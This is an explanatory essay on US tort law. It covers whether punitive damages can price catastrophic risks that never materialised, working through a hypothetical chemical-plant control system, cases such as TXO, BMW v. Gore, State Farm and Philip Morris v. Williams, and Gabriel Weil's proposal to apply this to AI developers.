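# Liability for catastrophes that did not happen: punitive damages and the pricing of unrealised risk

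## What is the problem with suing over a disaster that did not happen?

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Tort cases usually concern a loss that has already occurred, such as a broken leg or a burnt-out shop, and the court mainly aims to make whoever caused the loss pay for it. But the conduct that caused a small loss may also have put people in danger of a very large one. If the larger harm never happens, that danger is an unrealised risk.

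When a defendant has risked a disaster that did not happen, American courts can respond with punitive damages, which the defendant pays on top of compensation as a punishment and a deterrent. The Constitution limits these awards, and the limits matter most when the possible harm is larger than any company could pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed using punitive damages in this way against AI developers.

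### A worker, a control system and a cloud of gas

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a computerised control system for a chemical plant. Before anyone switches it on, there is a 1 in 2 chance that it will injure one worker, a loss of $2 million, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will release gas that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million a life, the release would be a loss of $100 billion. After the plant starts up, the worker is injured in an accident that had a 1 in 10 chance of killing him, but no gas escapes. He sues the company.

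American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil accepted that figure as the right order of magnitude but said that tort awards for a death tend to be lower, largely because tort law leaves out what a life is worth to the person who loses it. A jury might therefore award less than $100 billion, but the sum would still be far more than most companies could pay.

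Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. For the release, it is $100 billion divided by 1,000, or $100 million, which is 50 times the worker's own loss. That $100 million is an average, and nobody actually lost it. If a thousand plants switched on the same system, we would expect one of them to kill a town, and each plant's share of that loss would be $100 million. The worker's own risk of dying also has an expected harm, which is a tenth of $10 million, or $1 million.

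### What the worker has to prove

The most common tort is negligence, which means carelessness that injures someone. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a plaintiff ordinarily has to prove:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care, as a driver does to pedestrians.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of it.
- **Injury.** The plaintiff suffered a harm of a kind that the law recognises, typically to body or property.
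- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and it followed directly and foreseeably enough for the defendant to answer for it.

Because the control system is a product, the worker might also sue under products liability. He would have to show that a commercial seller sold him or his employer a defective product and that the defect injured him, but not that the maker was careless. For negligence claims, California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), also lists harm to the plaintiff, the defendant's negligence and the link between the two as separate things to prove. The worker can prove harm with his hospital records, but the 10,000 people in the town, who slept through the whole event, have no such evidence.

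Judges decide questions of law and juries decide questions of fact, though in a trial without a jury the judge does both. So the judge decides what standard of care applied, and the jury decides whether the defendant met it by considering what "a reasonably careful person" would have done (the wording of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024)). According to *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a set of teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School, the jury decides whether the plaintiff suffered any harm, but only the judge decides whether the law recognises that kind of harm. If a townsman claimed that the danger itself had harmed him, a judge could rule that the law does not recognise such harm and end the case before a jury heard any evidence about the gas.

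### Compensation and punishment

Compensatory damages are money to make up for the plaintiff's own losses, such as medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering, which is harder to price. The worker's compensatory damages are $2 million. The release adds nothing to them because it caused him no loss.

Punitive damages require more than ordinary carelessness. The usual American rule, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) describes it, reserves them for outrageous conduct: gross negligence, wilful or reckless indifference to other people's rights, or something worse. A reckless defendant knows, or has reason to know, facts that create a "high degree of risk" to others, and either goes ahead despite the danger or fails to see it when any reasonable person would have.

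A 1 in 2 chance of maiming a worker is surely a high degree of risk. It is less clear that a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a town is, because the phrase seems to refer to the odds, and the horror is mostly in how many people would die. The worker can be eligible for punitive damages without winning that argument. If the jury finds the maker reckless just because it knew the odds of the injury and sold the system anyway, punitive damages are available, and the risk of a release matters only to how large they should be.

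In most American states the jury picks the sum, and the trial judge and appeal courts review it for reasonableness. Large awards are uncommon. Cohen and Harbacek (2011), in *Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005*, a survey for the U.S. Bureau of Justice Statistics, found punitive damages in 5% of the trials that plaintiffs won, and in 3% of the tort trials. The median award was $64,000. Lawyers usually express the size of an award as the ratio of punitive damages to the harm they are compared with. In 76% of the trials with both punitive and compensatory damages, the punitive award was no more than three times the compensation. Only 8% of the trials with punitive damages had a ratio above 10 to 1. These figures are two decades old and leave out settlements, which end most lawsuits. Even so, an award of $100 million on top of the worker's $2 million, a ratio of 50 to 1, would be extremely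 unusual.

Such an award would also be unlawful in some places, even if the Constitution allowed it. When the U.S. Supreme Court surveyed the states in 2008, Virginia capped punitive damages at $350,000, Ohio limited them in most tort cases to twice the compensation (here, $4 million), and Nebraska did not allow them at all. England and Wales allowed them only in a few categories of case, and France and Germany did not have them.

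### Which rulings bind

Much of what follows from these rules depends on precedent, the earlier rulings that a court has to follow. Broadly, a ruling binds a later court when a majority of the judges on a higher court in the same system decided the same point of law. Tort law is mostly state law, made by judges case by case, so a ruling by Ohio's highest court binds other Ohio courts but can at most persuade courts in Texas.

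*Exxon Shipping* arose from a 1989 oil spill. The captain of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, who had been drinking, left the bridge shortly before a difficult turn, and the ship struck a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon, which an appeal court cut to $2.5 billion. The Supreme Court then had to decide, among other things, whether a shipowner must pay punitive damages for its captain's recklessness. The justices split evenly on that question, so the appeal court's answer stood for Exxon but set no Supreme Court precedent.

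A majority did agree on the amount, holding that punitive damages in such a case could not exceed the compensation, which it took to be $507.5 million. That ruling is binding only in maritime law, a field in which the federal courts make the rules themselves when Congress has not. As the law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker Illustrates The Supreme Court's Increasing Frustration* (2008) pointed out on the day of the decision, it does not bind a court that is applying state law to punitive damages. The worker's judge could therefore decline to follow the ruling even if he found it persuasive, but he would have to follow a Supreme Court majority on due process, the constitutional guarantee that limits how, and how heavily, a court may punish.

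### Why compensation is not enough

If a company's gas killed a town, the company would not have the money to pay the survivors and families who sued. The prospect of those lawsuits therefore gives companies too little reason to be careful, so the law cannot simply wait for a disaster to happen.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. A person or company is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court would award. Shavell observed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly as he treats one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he loses everything either way. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even when it should not, because it can lose at most $100 million.

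The model behind this is short. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises

*x* + *p(x)L*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Now suppose that the company has to pay for any accident it causes, but has assets of only *y*, less than *L*. If it looks only at its average result, it will minimise

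*x* + *p(x)y*

instead. An extra dollar of care now buys the company a smaller saving than it buys the public, so the company stops spending too early.

If the maker of the control system has $10 billion in assets and insurance, its expected payment for the release is a thousandth of that, or $10 million, although the expected harm is $100 million. (Weil's understanding, in the AXRP interview, was that insurance policies tend to top out at about $10 billion.) A $20 million safeguard that removed the danger would spare the town $100 million of expected harm but save the company only $10 million, so the company would lose money by installing it. Past the point of bankruptcy, Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the company "has no further reason to care" about how much worse things get. A cheap redesign that reduced the disaster from $100 billion to $10 billion would eliminate $90 million of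 expected harm but save the company nothing, because the smaller disaster would still ruin it.

That claim is only about money, and the people who run a chemical company presumably do not want to kill 10,000 of their neighbours and may also fear prison. Shavell's own results also qualify the claim. Under negligence law a company that takes proper care pays no damages, so even one with limited assets may find care worth the cost. Facing an expected bill of $10 million, the maker would spend $5 million on proper care, but not $20 million. However, courts tend to apply the standard of care to details. Weil notes that after a road accident they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A company may therefore meet the standard a court applies even if its worst decision was to sell the system at all.

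Insurance is the obvious remedy, but companies have little incentive to buy enough of it. If the man with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but they cannot make a company buy a $100 billion policy, because no insurer sells one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out some businesses that ought to operate, and that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are.

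### A small injury, or none

People use the phrase "near miss" for any event that did little or no harm but could have done far more. That category works well for engineers, but lawyers have to distinguish between two situations it includes.

In the control-system case, a worker was hurt, so he has a claim whether or not the release was ever possible. The only dispute is whether the danger to the town may increase what he collects. If he had been at lunch when the machinery failed, the maker would have been just as reckless and the town in just as much danger, with the same expected harm of $100 million. But no plaintiff could prove an injury, so ordinarily there would be no lawsuit in which a jury could award punitive damages. (Whether exposure to a danger can sometimes count as an injury in itself is a separate dispute.) This is an odd distinction if the goal is deterrence, because the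 system was equally dangerous whether or not the worker was at lunch.

The numbers are less tidy in real accidents. On 28 August 2008 a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers and injuring eight other people. The plant also stored methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reported in *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) that nobody had fully checked the computer controls before start-up and that operators had bypassed a safety interlock, as they had done in the past with managers' knowledge.

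A congressional committee concluded that the blast had come close to compromising the methyl isocyanate tank, Breen (2009) reported for the Associated Press. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated blast pressures and impact energies, and thought that a steel shield would have protected the tank. But it also found that if the flying vessel had struck the shield near the top, the frame could have hit a pipe and gas might have escaped. To put a price on that danger, a jury would have needed a probability, such as 1 in 1,000. The Board's finding showed only that a release was possible, and the two inquiries had not agreed on what nearly happened.

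The control-system case supplies the probabilities, so only the legal question remains. The worker has proved his injury and the maker's recklessness, and he will get his $2 million. The question is whether the court may also make the maker pay any of the $100 million. If it may not, the maker will never pay for most of that danger, because there is no loss to compensate when the gas stays in the tank, and the maker doesn't have enough money when it escapes. If it may, the worker collects a fortune for a risk to 10,000 strangers, none of whom lost anything or came to court.

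## May a court count the harm a defendant could have caused?

The Supreme Court gave its main answer in a dispute over natural gas in which nobody was in physical danger. In 1993 it upheld a punitive award 526 times the size of the plaintiffs' loss, and three of the justices did so largely because the plaintiffs might have lost far more. Later majorities adopted the idea of potential harm, meaning loss that the defendant's conduct could have caused but did not, and also tightened the limits on punitive awards. They did not decide whether potential harm covers an accident that could have been worse.

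### The gas under the Blevins Tract

In 1984 TXO, an oil and gas company, wanted to drill on the Blevins Tract, about a thousand acres in West Virginia. The Tug Fork Land Company owned the oil and gas, and Alliance Resources held the right to develop them. Stuart (1994), in *Mean, Stupid Defendants Jarring Our Constitutional Sensibilities*, describes TXO's offer to Alliance, which Alliance thought "phenomenal". TXO would pay Alliance $20 an acre and 22% of the revenue, and would cover all development costs. Alliance would have to return the money if TXO's lawyer decided that the title was bad.

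The lawyer found a 1958 deed in which Tug Fork had sold minerals under the land to a man named Leo Signaigo. With some effort, one could read it as giving him part of the gas. Signaigo told TXO that he had bought only the coal. TXO drafted a sworn statement saying that he and Tug Fork had never settled the point, but he refused to sign it. TXO then paid $6,000 to a later holder of his rights for a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever the seller owns, if anything. After recording this deed, TXO told Alliance about the supposed problem and tried to bargain down the royalty. Alliance refused to lower it, so TXO sued for a ruling on who owned the gas.

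Alliance countersued for slander of title, the tort of making a false claim that casts doubt on someone's ownership. The trial court found the 1958 deed clear and dismissed TXO's suit. Alliance's only loss was the $19,000 it had spent on lawyers. The jury awarded it that sum and $10 million in punitive damages.

If TXO had won, Alliance would have lost some or all of its royalties. Alliance's lawyer, Laurence Tribe, put them at $5 million for 15 wells and $8.3 million for 25, according to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court argument in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). Justice O'Connor could not find those totals in the record. Tribe conceded that no lower court had seen them, and that the jurors, who had heard the number of wells and the price of gas, would have had to do the multiplication themselves. Justice Kennedy thought the $8.3 million was highly exaggerated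 because it assumed that all 25 wells would succeed and didn't account for how long the money would take to arrive.

Tribe replied that TXO's own experts expected the price of gas to rise four or five times over the life of the wells, and that TXO had offered no rival figures at trial. But Alliance's brief to West Virginia's highest court had used a lower estimate of total revenue, about $13.7 million, made after one well produced less than expected. A 22% share of that is roughly $3 million.

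The justices who accepted Tribe's approach did not choose among the figures. They wrote that the award was not shockingly out of proportion to the potential loss, even if that loss was closer to $4 million, $2 million or $1 million. The ratio of punitive damages to potential harm ranges from 1.2 to 1 if the potential harm was $8.3 million to 10 to 1 if it was $1 million.

They also did not multiply the loss by the chance that the scheme would work. Stuart calls TXO's claim "hopeless". If the claim had a 1 in 20 chance of taking $5 million in royalties, the expected harm was $250,000, and the ratio of punitive damages to expected harm would have been 40 to 1. A court that follows *TXO* strictly therefore considers how much the plaintiff would have lost if the defendant had succeeded, but does not have to consider how likely success was.

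The opinion explained why harm that never happened should count by borrowing an example from *Garnes v. Fleming Landfill*, a 1991 decision of West Virginia's highest court. A man fires a gun wildly into a crowd but, by luck, hits nobody, and the only damage is to a $10 pair of glasses. Compensation would be $10, but a jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars in punitive damages to discourage people from doing it again.

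### Three votes out of nine

Only Justices Stevens, Rehnquist and Blackmun endorsed this reasoning. Their opinion was a plurality, which means it had the most support on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages Awards* (Burrows, 2007), a report for Congress, quotes the central passage, which says the jury could consider the harm TXO would have caused its "intended victim" had "the wrongful plan" succeeded, as well as possible harm to other victims if similar conduct went undeterred.

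Three more justices voted to uphold the award for other reasons. Kennedy wanted courts to look at why the jury had chosen its figure. He thought an award would violate due process if it came from bias or passion rather than a wish to punish and deter, and that TXO's malice could explain this one. According to Stuart, Kennedy did not accept potential harm as a justification for the amount. Scalia and Thomas thought that due process guaranteed TXO a proper procedure, which it had received, but not a reasonable award.

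O'Connor dissented, joined by White and, for the most part, Souter. At oral argument she had told Tribe that he seemed to be trying to "concoct something" that might have justified the award if the jury had seen it. In her dissent, she argued that the lost royalties were an estimate lawyers produced after the verdict to defend a $10 million award that the jury had probably reached in some other way. She noted that the jurors had repeatedly heard how rich TXO was, that the company came from out of state, and that the judge had told them punitive damages could provide "additional compensation" without saying for what.

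So a later court had good reason to doubt how much *TXO* had decided. Stuart counted at most four justices for any test of reasonableness, and concluded that if only a majority can make a binding rule, the case had made none. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), courts read a split decision by looking for the narrowest ground on which the justices supporting the result agreed. But in *TXO* one group had looked at lost royalties, Kennedy at the jury's motives, and Scalia and Thomas only at procedure. It is hard to see what they agreed on beyond upholding the award.

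The plurality also endorsed potential harm in a case where the parties had barely argued about the principle and the defendant had conceded it. A justice asked TXO's lawyer, Carter Phillips, whether he accepted that expected or anticipated harm could serve as the baseline for an award even if it never happened. "Exactly," he answered. He objected that nobody had tried the case that way, and he would have been content for a new jury to hear evidence about the royalties.

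### How a majority took it up

The Los Angeles Times (1993), reporting on *TXO*, observed that the justices had noticed soaring punitive verdicts but had been unwilling to call them unconstitutional. They changed course three years later. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a buyer had discovered that BMW had repainted his new car to cover damage and sold it without telling him. He had $4,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 500 to 1, and five justices ruled that the punitive award violated due process. They told courts to apply three tests:

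1. How reprehensible was the defendant's conduct?
2. Is the award in reasonable proportion to the harm?
3. How does it compare with the civil penalties for similar misconduct?

For the second test, the majority asked whether the award bore a reasonable relationship to the harm "likely to result" from the conduct as well as to the harm that had occurred. The quoted words came from a checklist that Alabama's courts used to review punitive awards. A majority of the Supreme Court had described that checklist with approval before *TXO*, in *Pacific Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Haslip* (1991).

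The five justices in the *BMW* majority were Stevens, O'Connor, Kennedy, Souter and Breyer. Kennedy had refused to rely on potential harm in *TXO*, and O'Connor and Souter had dissented, but all three joined the *BMW* opinion, which treated potential harm as part of the test. The opinion described the relevant ratio in *TXO* as no more than 10 to 1, which makes sense only if one counts the royalties that Alliance never lost.

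This gave potential harm the majority support it had lacked, although the Court made little use of it in *BMW*. Repainting the car did not threaten anyone with greater harm, as the Court acknowledged. It could therefore strike down the award without deciding how to value a harm that had not happened, or what sort of harm would qualify. Remarks that a court did not need for its decision are called dicta. They do not strictly bind later courts, but lower courts rarely ignore them when they come from the Supreme Court.

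Kennedy wrote the opinion for a six-to-three majority of the U.S. Supreme Court in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a crash that killed one driver and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled both claims for his policy limit of $50,000, but it went to trial and assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. The jury found against Campbell for $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the $135,849 above the limit, and its lawyer suggested that the couple put for-sale signs on their property. State Farm eventually paid the full amount, but the Campbells sued anyway and were awarded $1 million in compensation, mainly for a year and a half of distress, and $145 million in punitive damages.

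Kennedy described the second test as comparing the award with the "harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff". The Court again declined to set a fixed limit, but Kennedy wrote that in practice few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio "to a significant degree" would satisfy due process. He also pointed to 700 years of statutes that had doubled, tripled or quadrupled a victim's damages as punishment. The 145-to-1 award was far outside that range. The most relevant civil penalty in Utah was a $10,000 fine for fraud, so the third test did not help the Campbells either.

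The opinion does not use the same measure throughout. Its single-digit guideline compares punitive damages with compensatory damages, which cover only harm that has occurred. If that is always the comparison, potential harm might help a plaintiff justify a ratio of 8 to 1 rather than 2 to 1, but it could not lift an award much above nine times the compensation. Alternatively, the guideline describes the usual case, in which nothing much worse had threatened the plaintiff, and a court dealing with a case like *TXO* should include the potential harm in the ratio. That reading fits better with *BMW*'s account of *TXO* as a 10-to-1 case, since the punitive award in *TXO* was 526 times the compensation and the Court has never disowned the result.

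The Campbells also had a near miss, because they might have had to sell their property to pay the $135,849. The Court said only that their economic injuries were minor, since State Farm had paid before they sued. Adding that sum to their $1 million in compensatory damages would have lowered the ratio from 145 to 1 to about 128 to 1. The case would have come out the same way with or without the addition, so it tells us little about whether courts may count potential harm.

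A large ratio can also be justified without counting potential harm. The Court said that a ratio higher than those it had previously upheld may be acceptable when "a particularly egregious act" causes only a small economic loss, or when an injury is hard to detect or to value. The man with the gun would qualify, because he owes only $10 in compensation. But the Court added that when compensation is substantial, an equal award of punitive damages may be the most that due process allows. It considered the Campbells' $1 million in compensation substantial, and suggested that they should receive about the same amount in punitive damages.

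The worker in the control-system case has compensatory damages of $2 million, so a court would probably call them substantial too. If the accident had done him only minor harm, he could ask for a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

Utah's highest court had also argued that the award should be large because State Farm would be punished in at most 1 of every 50,000 cases. An economist would find that reasonable, because a company that pays so rarely for its wrongs has little reason to stop. The Supreme Court replied that the argument had little to do with the Campbells' actual harm. It also said that a court may not use punitive damages to decide "other parties' hypothetical claims", and in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) it developed that point into a rule about people outside the lawsuit.

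### One to one at sea

In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the tanker case, the Court did adopt a fixed ratio. Its main worry was that punitive awards were unpredictable, so defendants who had behaved similarly could owe very different amounts. Studies of jury verdicts showed that the median punitive award was less than the compensation. The Court took this as a rough guide to what juries thought fair and set the maximum ratio of punitive damages to compensation at 1 to 1.

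The Court had in mind cases like Exxon's, where the defendant had been reckless but had not intended the harm or acted mainly for gain. The compensation was large, and a tanker spill was certain to be noticed. The maker of the control system could say most of this about itself, unless the worker proved that it had skipped a safeguard to save money.

A defendant in a state court could not insist on the 1-to-1 limit from Exxon, which binds only in maritime cases. But it will certainly quote the Supreme Court's footnote saying that the constitutional limit in Exxon's case "may well be 1:1".

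The Court's later punitive damages cases include *Atlantic Sounding Co. v. Townsend* (2009), brought by an injured sailor, and *Opati v. Republic of Sudan* (2020), brought by victims of terrorism. Both concerned whether the plaintiffs could claim punitive damages at all, and the Court did not say in either case how to count a harm that did not happen.

### A failed plan and a lucky accident

As Tribe pointed out, the royalties TXO hoped to gain were the royalties Alliance would have lost, so potential harm is a natural measure of the punishment. A company that has to pay only $19,000 when it tries to steal $5 million and fails has reason to try again.

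The maker of the control system has no such plan, and gains nothing if gas kills the town. It gains from being reckless only by saving money on safety. Phillips argued in *TXO* that to deter a wrong, a court need only take away the profit, multiplied to allow for the wrongdoers who get away. Suppose the maker saved $20 million by leaving out a safeguard. The system had a 1 in 2 chance of injuring a worker, so about half of such makers would end up in court, and Phillips's method gives $40 million. The number of people in the town, 10,000, does not affect this figure. The method works only if a court can find out what the maker saved and how often others escape, but both are at least facts about what happened.

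The wording of the opinions also favours the maker. The *TXO* plurality wrote about an intended victim and a wrongful plan, and Kennedy based his vote on malice. *BMW* referred to harm "likely to result", and a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance is not likely in any ordinary sense. In *State Farm*, the Court said that reprehensibility depends partly on whether the harm came from "intentional malice, trickery, or deceit, or mere accident".

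The plurality's example of the gunman, however, suggests that potential harm can count even when nobody schemed to cause it. He has no plan or intended victim and makes no profit, so he would be a very poor example if a scheme were required. West Virginia's highest court had sorted defendants into the "really mean", the "really stupid", and the really stupid who could have done great harm but happened to do little. It put TXO among the really mean. The gunman surely belongs in the last group, with the careless factory owner whose tank did not burst. The plurality said that these labels were not essential to the result, but it still used the gunman to justify that result.

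*State Farm* refers to potential harm to the plaintiff without mentioning a plan, and its list of reprehensible conduct includes "reckless disregard" for other people's health or safety. A person can be reckless only about something that might happen. If disregard for danger is a reason to punish a defendant, it would be strange to forbid the court to ask how great the danger was.

Potential harm is probably best read to include accidents, but *TXO* gives much more support for counting the worse outcome when that outcome was probable. Anyone who fires into a crowd is likely to hit somebody, so the gunman satisfies both *BMW*'s wording and the plurality's. We can infer much less from the example about a man who fires into a forest where a crowd is present one day in a thousand.

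The choice makes a large difference to the worker's award. If the court counts only the $2 million he lost, a 9-to-1 ratio gives $18 million and a 1-to-1 ratio gives $2 million. But the accident also had a 1 in 10 chance of killing him, a loss valued at $10 million. If the court counts his death at full value, as the plurality counted Alliance's royalties, the same ratios give $90 million and $10 million. If it first multiplies that value by the odds, the potential harm is only $1 million, which is less than he actually lost, so his lawyer would have little reason to raise it.

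None of these sums includes the $100 million of expected harm from a gas release, because *State Farm* refers to potential harm "to the plaintiff" and that danger was to the town.

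## May the danger to people outside the lawsuit set the amount?

The Supreme Court has barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. The case that set this rule was against a cigarette maker whose other victims were ill or dead. In the control-system case, a gas release would have killed people in the town who are not suing, but all 10,000 residents are unharmed. The Court did not say whether its ban also covers a danger that hurt nobody. The worker can collect the $100 million for the town only if the ban does not cover such a danger.

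### The other smokers

Jesse Williams smoked heavily for many years, mainly Marlboros, and died of lung cancer. His widow, Mayola, sued the maker, Philip Morris, in Oregon. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the jury found that smoking had killed him, that he had smoked largely because he thought it was safe, and that Philip Morris had knowingly led him to think so. For this deceit the jury awarded about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of about 97 to 1.

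Mrs Williams's lawyer had asked the jurors to think about how many other people like Jesse Williams there had been in Oregon over 40 years. He told them that cigarettes would kill ten in every hundred smokers, and that Philip Morris, with a third of the market, would account for one in three of those deaths. Philip Morris asked the judge to tell the jury not to punish it for harm to other people, who could bring their own lawsuits. The judge refused, and said only that punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, not to compensate. The judge later cut the award to $32 million, but an appeal court restored the full sum and Oregon's highest court upheld it.

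Punitive awards that punished a defendant for all the harm it did to society were common at the time. *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams* (Colby, 2008) calls them "total harm" punitive damages. In 2002 a California jury awarded one smoker with lung cancer $850,000 in compensation and $28 billion in punitive damages. Colby thought that no rational system could impose such a penalty for one person's illness, but that it was not necessarily unreasonable for millions of illnesses and deaths.

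Five justices set aside the Oregon judgment. FindLaw, a legal website, lists Roberts, Kennedy, Souter and Alito as joining the opinion, which Breyer wrote. They held that due process forbids a state to use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring "nonparties", meaning people who are not in the lawsuit and whom nobody in it represents. They gave three reasons:

1. A defendant must have the chance to present every available defence. Philip Morris might have shown that a particular smoker knew the risks or never believed its statements, but it could not do so for smokers who were not in court.
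2. The jury would have almost no standard to apply. It would have to guess how many other victims there were, how badly they were hurt and in what circumstances.
3. The Court could find no authority for using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming others.

The Court did not decide whether $79.5 million was too much. It sent the case back to the Oregon courts, which might order a new trial or change the amount.

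### Where harm to strangers may count

Of the three *BMW* tests, the one that compares the award with the harm leaves the least room for considering people outside the lawsuit. Breyer accepted that a court may consider potential harm, but wrote that the Court had always meant "harm potentially caused the plaintiff". He cited *State Farm*, which uses those terms, and *TXO*, which supports him less. The royalties in *TXO* were the plaintiff's own, but the plurality also mentioned possible harm to other victims if similar conduct went undeterred. In *BMW*, the Court had even called a calculation "error-free" though it probably included harm to other buyers. Breyer explained that the remark was about other kinds of error, and that *BMW* had left the question of harm to others open.

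A jury may consider harm or danger to people outside the lawsuit when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was. Harm to other people can help to show that the defendant endangered the public and so behaved worse. Breyer added that even where nobody else was harmed, a lawyer may argue that the conduct "posed a grave risk to the public", which fairly describes the control-system case. He also thought that conduct which risks harm to many people is probably more reprehensible than conduct which risks harm to a few.

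A jury may not punish the defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. If the evidence or the lawyers' arguments create a significant risk that jurors will do this, the trial court must protect against it when the defendant asks. States can choose the method, and several have rewritten their model jury instructions. Horvitz & Levy's *New Law Review Article on Philip Morris v. Williams* (2010) reports that Benjamin Zipursky, a law professor, approved of California's wording but thought Ohio's a little better.

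So the worker's lawyer may tell the jury that 10,000 people could have died, and that a company willing to run that risk deserves a heavier punishment. If gas had injured some of them, he could not ask for a sum for each person injured. He would like to ask for $10,000 for each person endangered (a thousandth of $10 million), or $100 million for the town.

### Four justices who saw no difference

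Stevens, who had supported counting potential harm in *TXO* and written the majority opinion in *BMW*, dissented in *Williams*. He wrote that the majority's distinction "eludes me". He argued that if a jury raises an award because injuries to strangers made the conduct more reprehensible, it is punishing the defendant for those injuries. In his view, a murderer whose bomb also injures dozens of bystanders deserves a heavier sentence than one who hurts only his victim, and he saw no reason to treat a company that deceived thousands of smokers differently.

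Stevens agreed that making Philip Morris compensate strangers through Mrs Williams's lawsuit might well be unconstitutional, but nobody had tried to measure the strangers' losses or asked the jury to award compensation for them. He saw punitive damages as much like a criminal fine, a sanction for public harm that the defendant had "caused or threatened". Oregon's law strengthened the comparison because it sent at least part of the award to the state. On his view, the danger to the town could increase what the maker pays.

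Ginsburg, joined by Scalia and Thomas, thought the Oregon courts had already done what the majority wanted. The proper question was how much harm Philip Morris had been prepared to inflict on smokers in general, and she found nothing in the evidence or the instructions that pointed the jury elsewhere. She also thought the instruction that Philip Morris had requested would have confused anyone. It told jurors that they could consider harm to others when deciding what relationship between the punishment and Williams's injury was reasonable, and then told them not to punish the company for that harm. The majority never said whether this instruction was correct. (Thomas, writing separately, repeated his view that the Constitution does not limit the size of punitive awards at all.)

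Colby quotes another commentator, Daniel Agle, who makes the same complaint in a mock jury instruction. Under it, jurors may consider injuries to strangers when they decide how reprehensible the conduct was, but not when they set the amount, even though reprehensibility is the most important factor in setting the amount.

Treating danger to other people as a reason for harsher punishment can differ in practice from adding a penalty for each person endangered, though the distinction does sound absurd. A judge may give a drunk driver a longer sentence because his car was full of children, without adding a year for each child. The danger makes the offence more serious, but the maximum sentence for drunk driving still applies. Similarly, danger to the town can justify punishing the maker near the top of the range that the worker's own harm allows. A charge of $10,000 for each person endangered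 would replace that range with an amount based on the number of people outside the lawsuit.

### A danger that injured nobody

The worker's best argument is that the Court's ban, as worded, concerns injury that the defendant "inflicts upon nonparties", and the maker inflicted no injury on the town. Breyer discussed conduct that endangers the public without hurting anyone when he was explaining what a lawyer may argue, and he did not say that the jury must ignore such danger when it sets the amount.

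The Court's first reason also applies poorly to the worker's case. Philip Morris needed to question individual smokers because each had made his own decision to smoke, and some might have known that smoking was dangerous. The people in the town made no such decision about the gas. The maker still gets its chance to defend itself, because it can dispute everything that matters about the danger, including the chance of a release, the direction of the wind and the number of people at home, without calling any resident as a witness.

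Philip Morris also worried that other smokers could sue and other juries could punish it again. As long as danger alone does not count as an injury, nobody in the town can sue, so the maker would not pay the worker for the danger and then pay the residents too. But it could still pay several people inside the plant for the same danger. If the ten deaths and injuries in the Bayer explosion had each led to an award for the full danger from the methyl isocyanate tank, the company would have paid for that danger ten times. Weil's formula divides the charge among the injured, but the jury in the first lawsuit may not know how many more will follow.

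The maker would begin with Breyer's passage on potential harm, which limits the potential harm a court may count to harm the defendant could have caused the plaintiff. If the $100 million may not enter the ratio as potential harm, the worker can hardly have the same figure counted on another basis. He might reply, correctly, that the passage was unnecessary to the decision, because *Williams* was about people who had actually been hurt. But it is part of the Court's explanation of its third reason, and few lower courts would feel free to ignore it.

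The complaint about missing standards is harder to assess. Marlboros had killed a definite number of Oregonians, even if the trial was unlikely to establish it, but the number of people a release would have killed can only be estimated, and the estimate depends on the weather and the time of day. In that respect an unrealised danger leaves the jury with even more to guess. But the trial could examine this estimate properly, with experts on both sides, whereas Mrs Williams's jury heard a rough percentage in her lawyer's closing speech. The hypothetical case makes estimating the danger look easier than it is, because everyone in it knows that the odds were 1 in 1,000.

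The maker can also argue that it would be strange to let the worker's jury add $100 million when nobody in the town died. If the gas had escaped and killed all 10,000 people, and the worker had survived and sued, his jury could not have punished the maker directly for even one of those deaths. The worker would answer that after a real disaster the families could bring their own claims, so his jury would not need to punish the maker for them. But the Court made no exception for smokers whose families would never sue, and after a disaster on this scale the families could not collect most of what the maker owed them.

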